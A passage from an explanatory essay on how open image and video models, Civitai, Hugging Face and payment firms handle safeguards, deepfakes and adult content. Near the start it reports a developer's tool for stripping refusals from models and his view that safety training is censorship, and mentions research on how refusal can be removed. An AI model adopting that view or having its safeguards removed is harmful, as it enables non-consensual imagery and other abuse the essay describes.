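People who build and share open models disagree about what they owe others. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that the tool just "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, whoever misuses the answers is responsible.

Distrust of central control is part of the same outlook. Civitai calls its original site "freedom-first" and wants communities to run their own versions so that nobody can shut them all down. It also has a commercial interest in escaping payment firms. The argument has support in government too. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, accusing the leading closed AI companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition".

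Kamachee and colleagues defend the opposing norm. One of them works at EleutherAI, which publishes open models. They argue that developers who release capable video models without filtering the training data or adding lasting safeguards "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm", and that hosts amplify the harm if they don't actively moderate such models. Under this norm, developers could still publish weights after taking precautions.

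The two sides disagree about whether one developer's restraint achieves anything once a less careful one has released a similar model. Kamachee and colleagues reply that making abuse harder reduces it, even if some people still manage it. Some researchers are undecided, including Andrew Arditi, whose work helped explain how refusal can be removed. He told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

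Stability AI's experience shows how users can turn away from a model because of its safeguards. The company filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, and some users complained that the model was useless for making such images. Civitai lists 37,075 adult variants of the first generation of Stable Diffusion but only 186 of the second. The filter explains only part of this difference. Ratios given by Kamachee and colleagues imply that non-adult variants also fell, from about 76,000 to about 900, so users largely abandoned the model for every purpose. The adult share of all variants fell from about a third to a sixth, which is a better measure of the filter's effect.

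After the backlash, Stability AI appears to have resumed training on adult images for its next major model, SDXL, which has 19,015 adult variants on Civitai. Other changes to the models may also have affected their popularity, but the episode fits the earlier market example, in which the only developer to add a safeguard loses users to products without it, including its own older ones.

### Who has something to lose

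A norm has more influence on a company that would lose money by ignoring it. Hugging Face needs business customers, and TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) presents the gaps in Hugging Face's safeguards as a risk for companies choosing a supplier. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could add to this pressure, since Nvidia also has a reputation to protect. Investors seem to have less influence. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Civitai, yet the site continued to host models of real people until its payment firms objected.

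Some uploaders also depend on outside companies for income. Wang and colleagues collected 1,393 links from model descriptions to outside sites, and 43% led to services such as Patreon, where creators sell images, memberships or better versions of their models. One group behind 668 models had completed 914 paid commissions. Payment firms could put pressure on these sellers without a court having to identify them. But they have no such leverage over anonymous uploaders who earn nothing from their models, and who may even gain status by defying a ban.

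Sellers who accept cryptocurrency avoid card companies, but they still need other services. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) covers a study of 88 websites with AI-generated intimate images made without consent, including 38 sites devoted to them. Among the suppliers the researchers could identify, Cloudflare was the most common for hosting, Google for security certificates and advertising, and Proton for email. These firms could make the sites harder to run, although an operator with few customers and no public name can change suppliers more easily than Civitai could.

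### Payment firms as censors

Payment firms can also get lawful work removed, and the people who lose it have little say. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes pressure on Itch.io, a site that sells independent games, and quotes a critic who says "we're really hamstringing the future of arts and communication". Civitai says the January demand would have removed lawful images of invented adults, however well the site moderated them. The spring rules also banned pictures of hypnosis and of guns pointed at people. The deleted models of real people included two of Vladimir Putin, which someone might have wanted for satire.

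Payment firms have also been inconsistent. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that Stripe refused to serve people in the adult industry while it processed payments for sites used to make sexual images of people without their consent. A rule against sexual content can therefore exclude consenting performers without stopping the most harmful abuse.

A rule based on consent would be easier to defend. Civitai says it is working with others on ways to verify consent, which could allow models of people who have agreed to them. Payment firms could accept such checks, publish their criteria and let sites appeal. But checking consent costs more than banning a whole category, and a payment firm earns little from any one site, while the creators of lawful work bear most of the loss from a ban. Payment firms therefore have a financial reason to prefer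 the broader ban.
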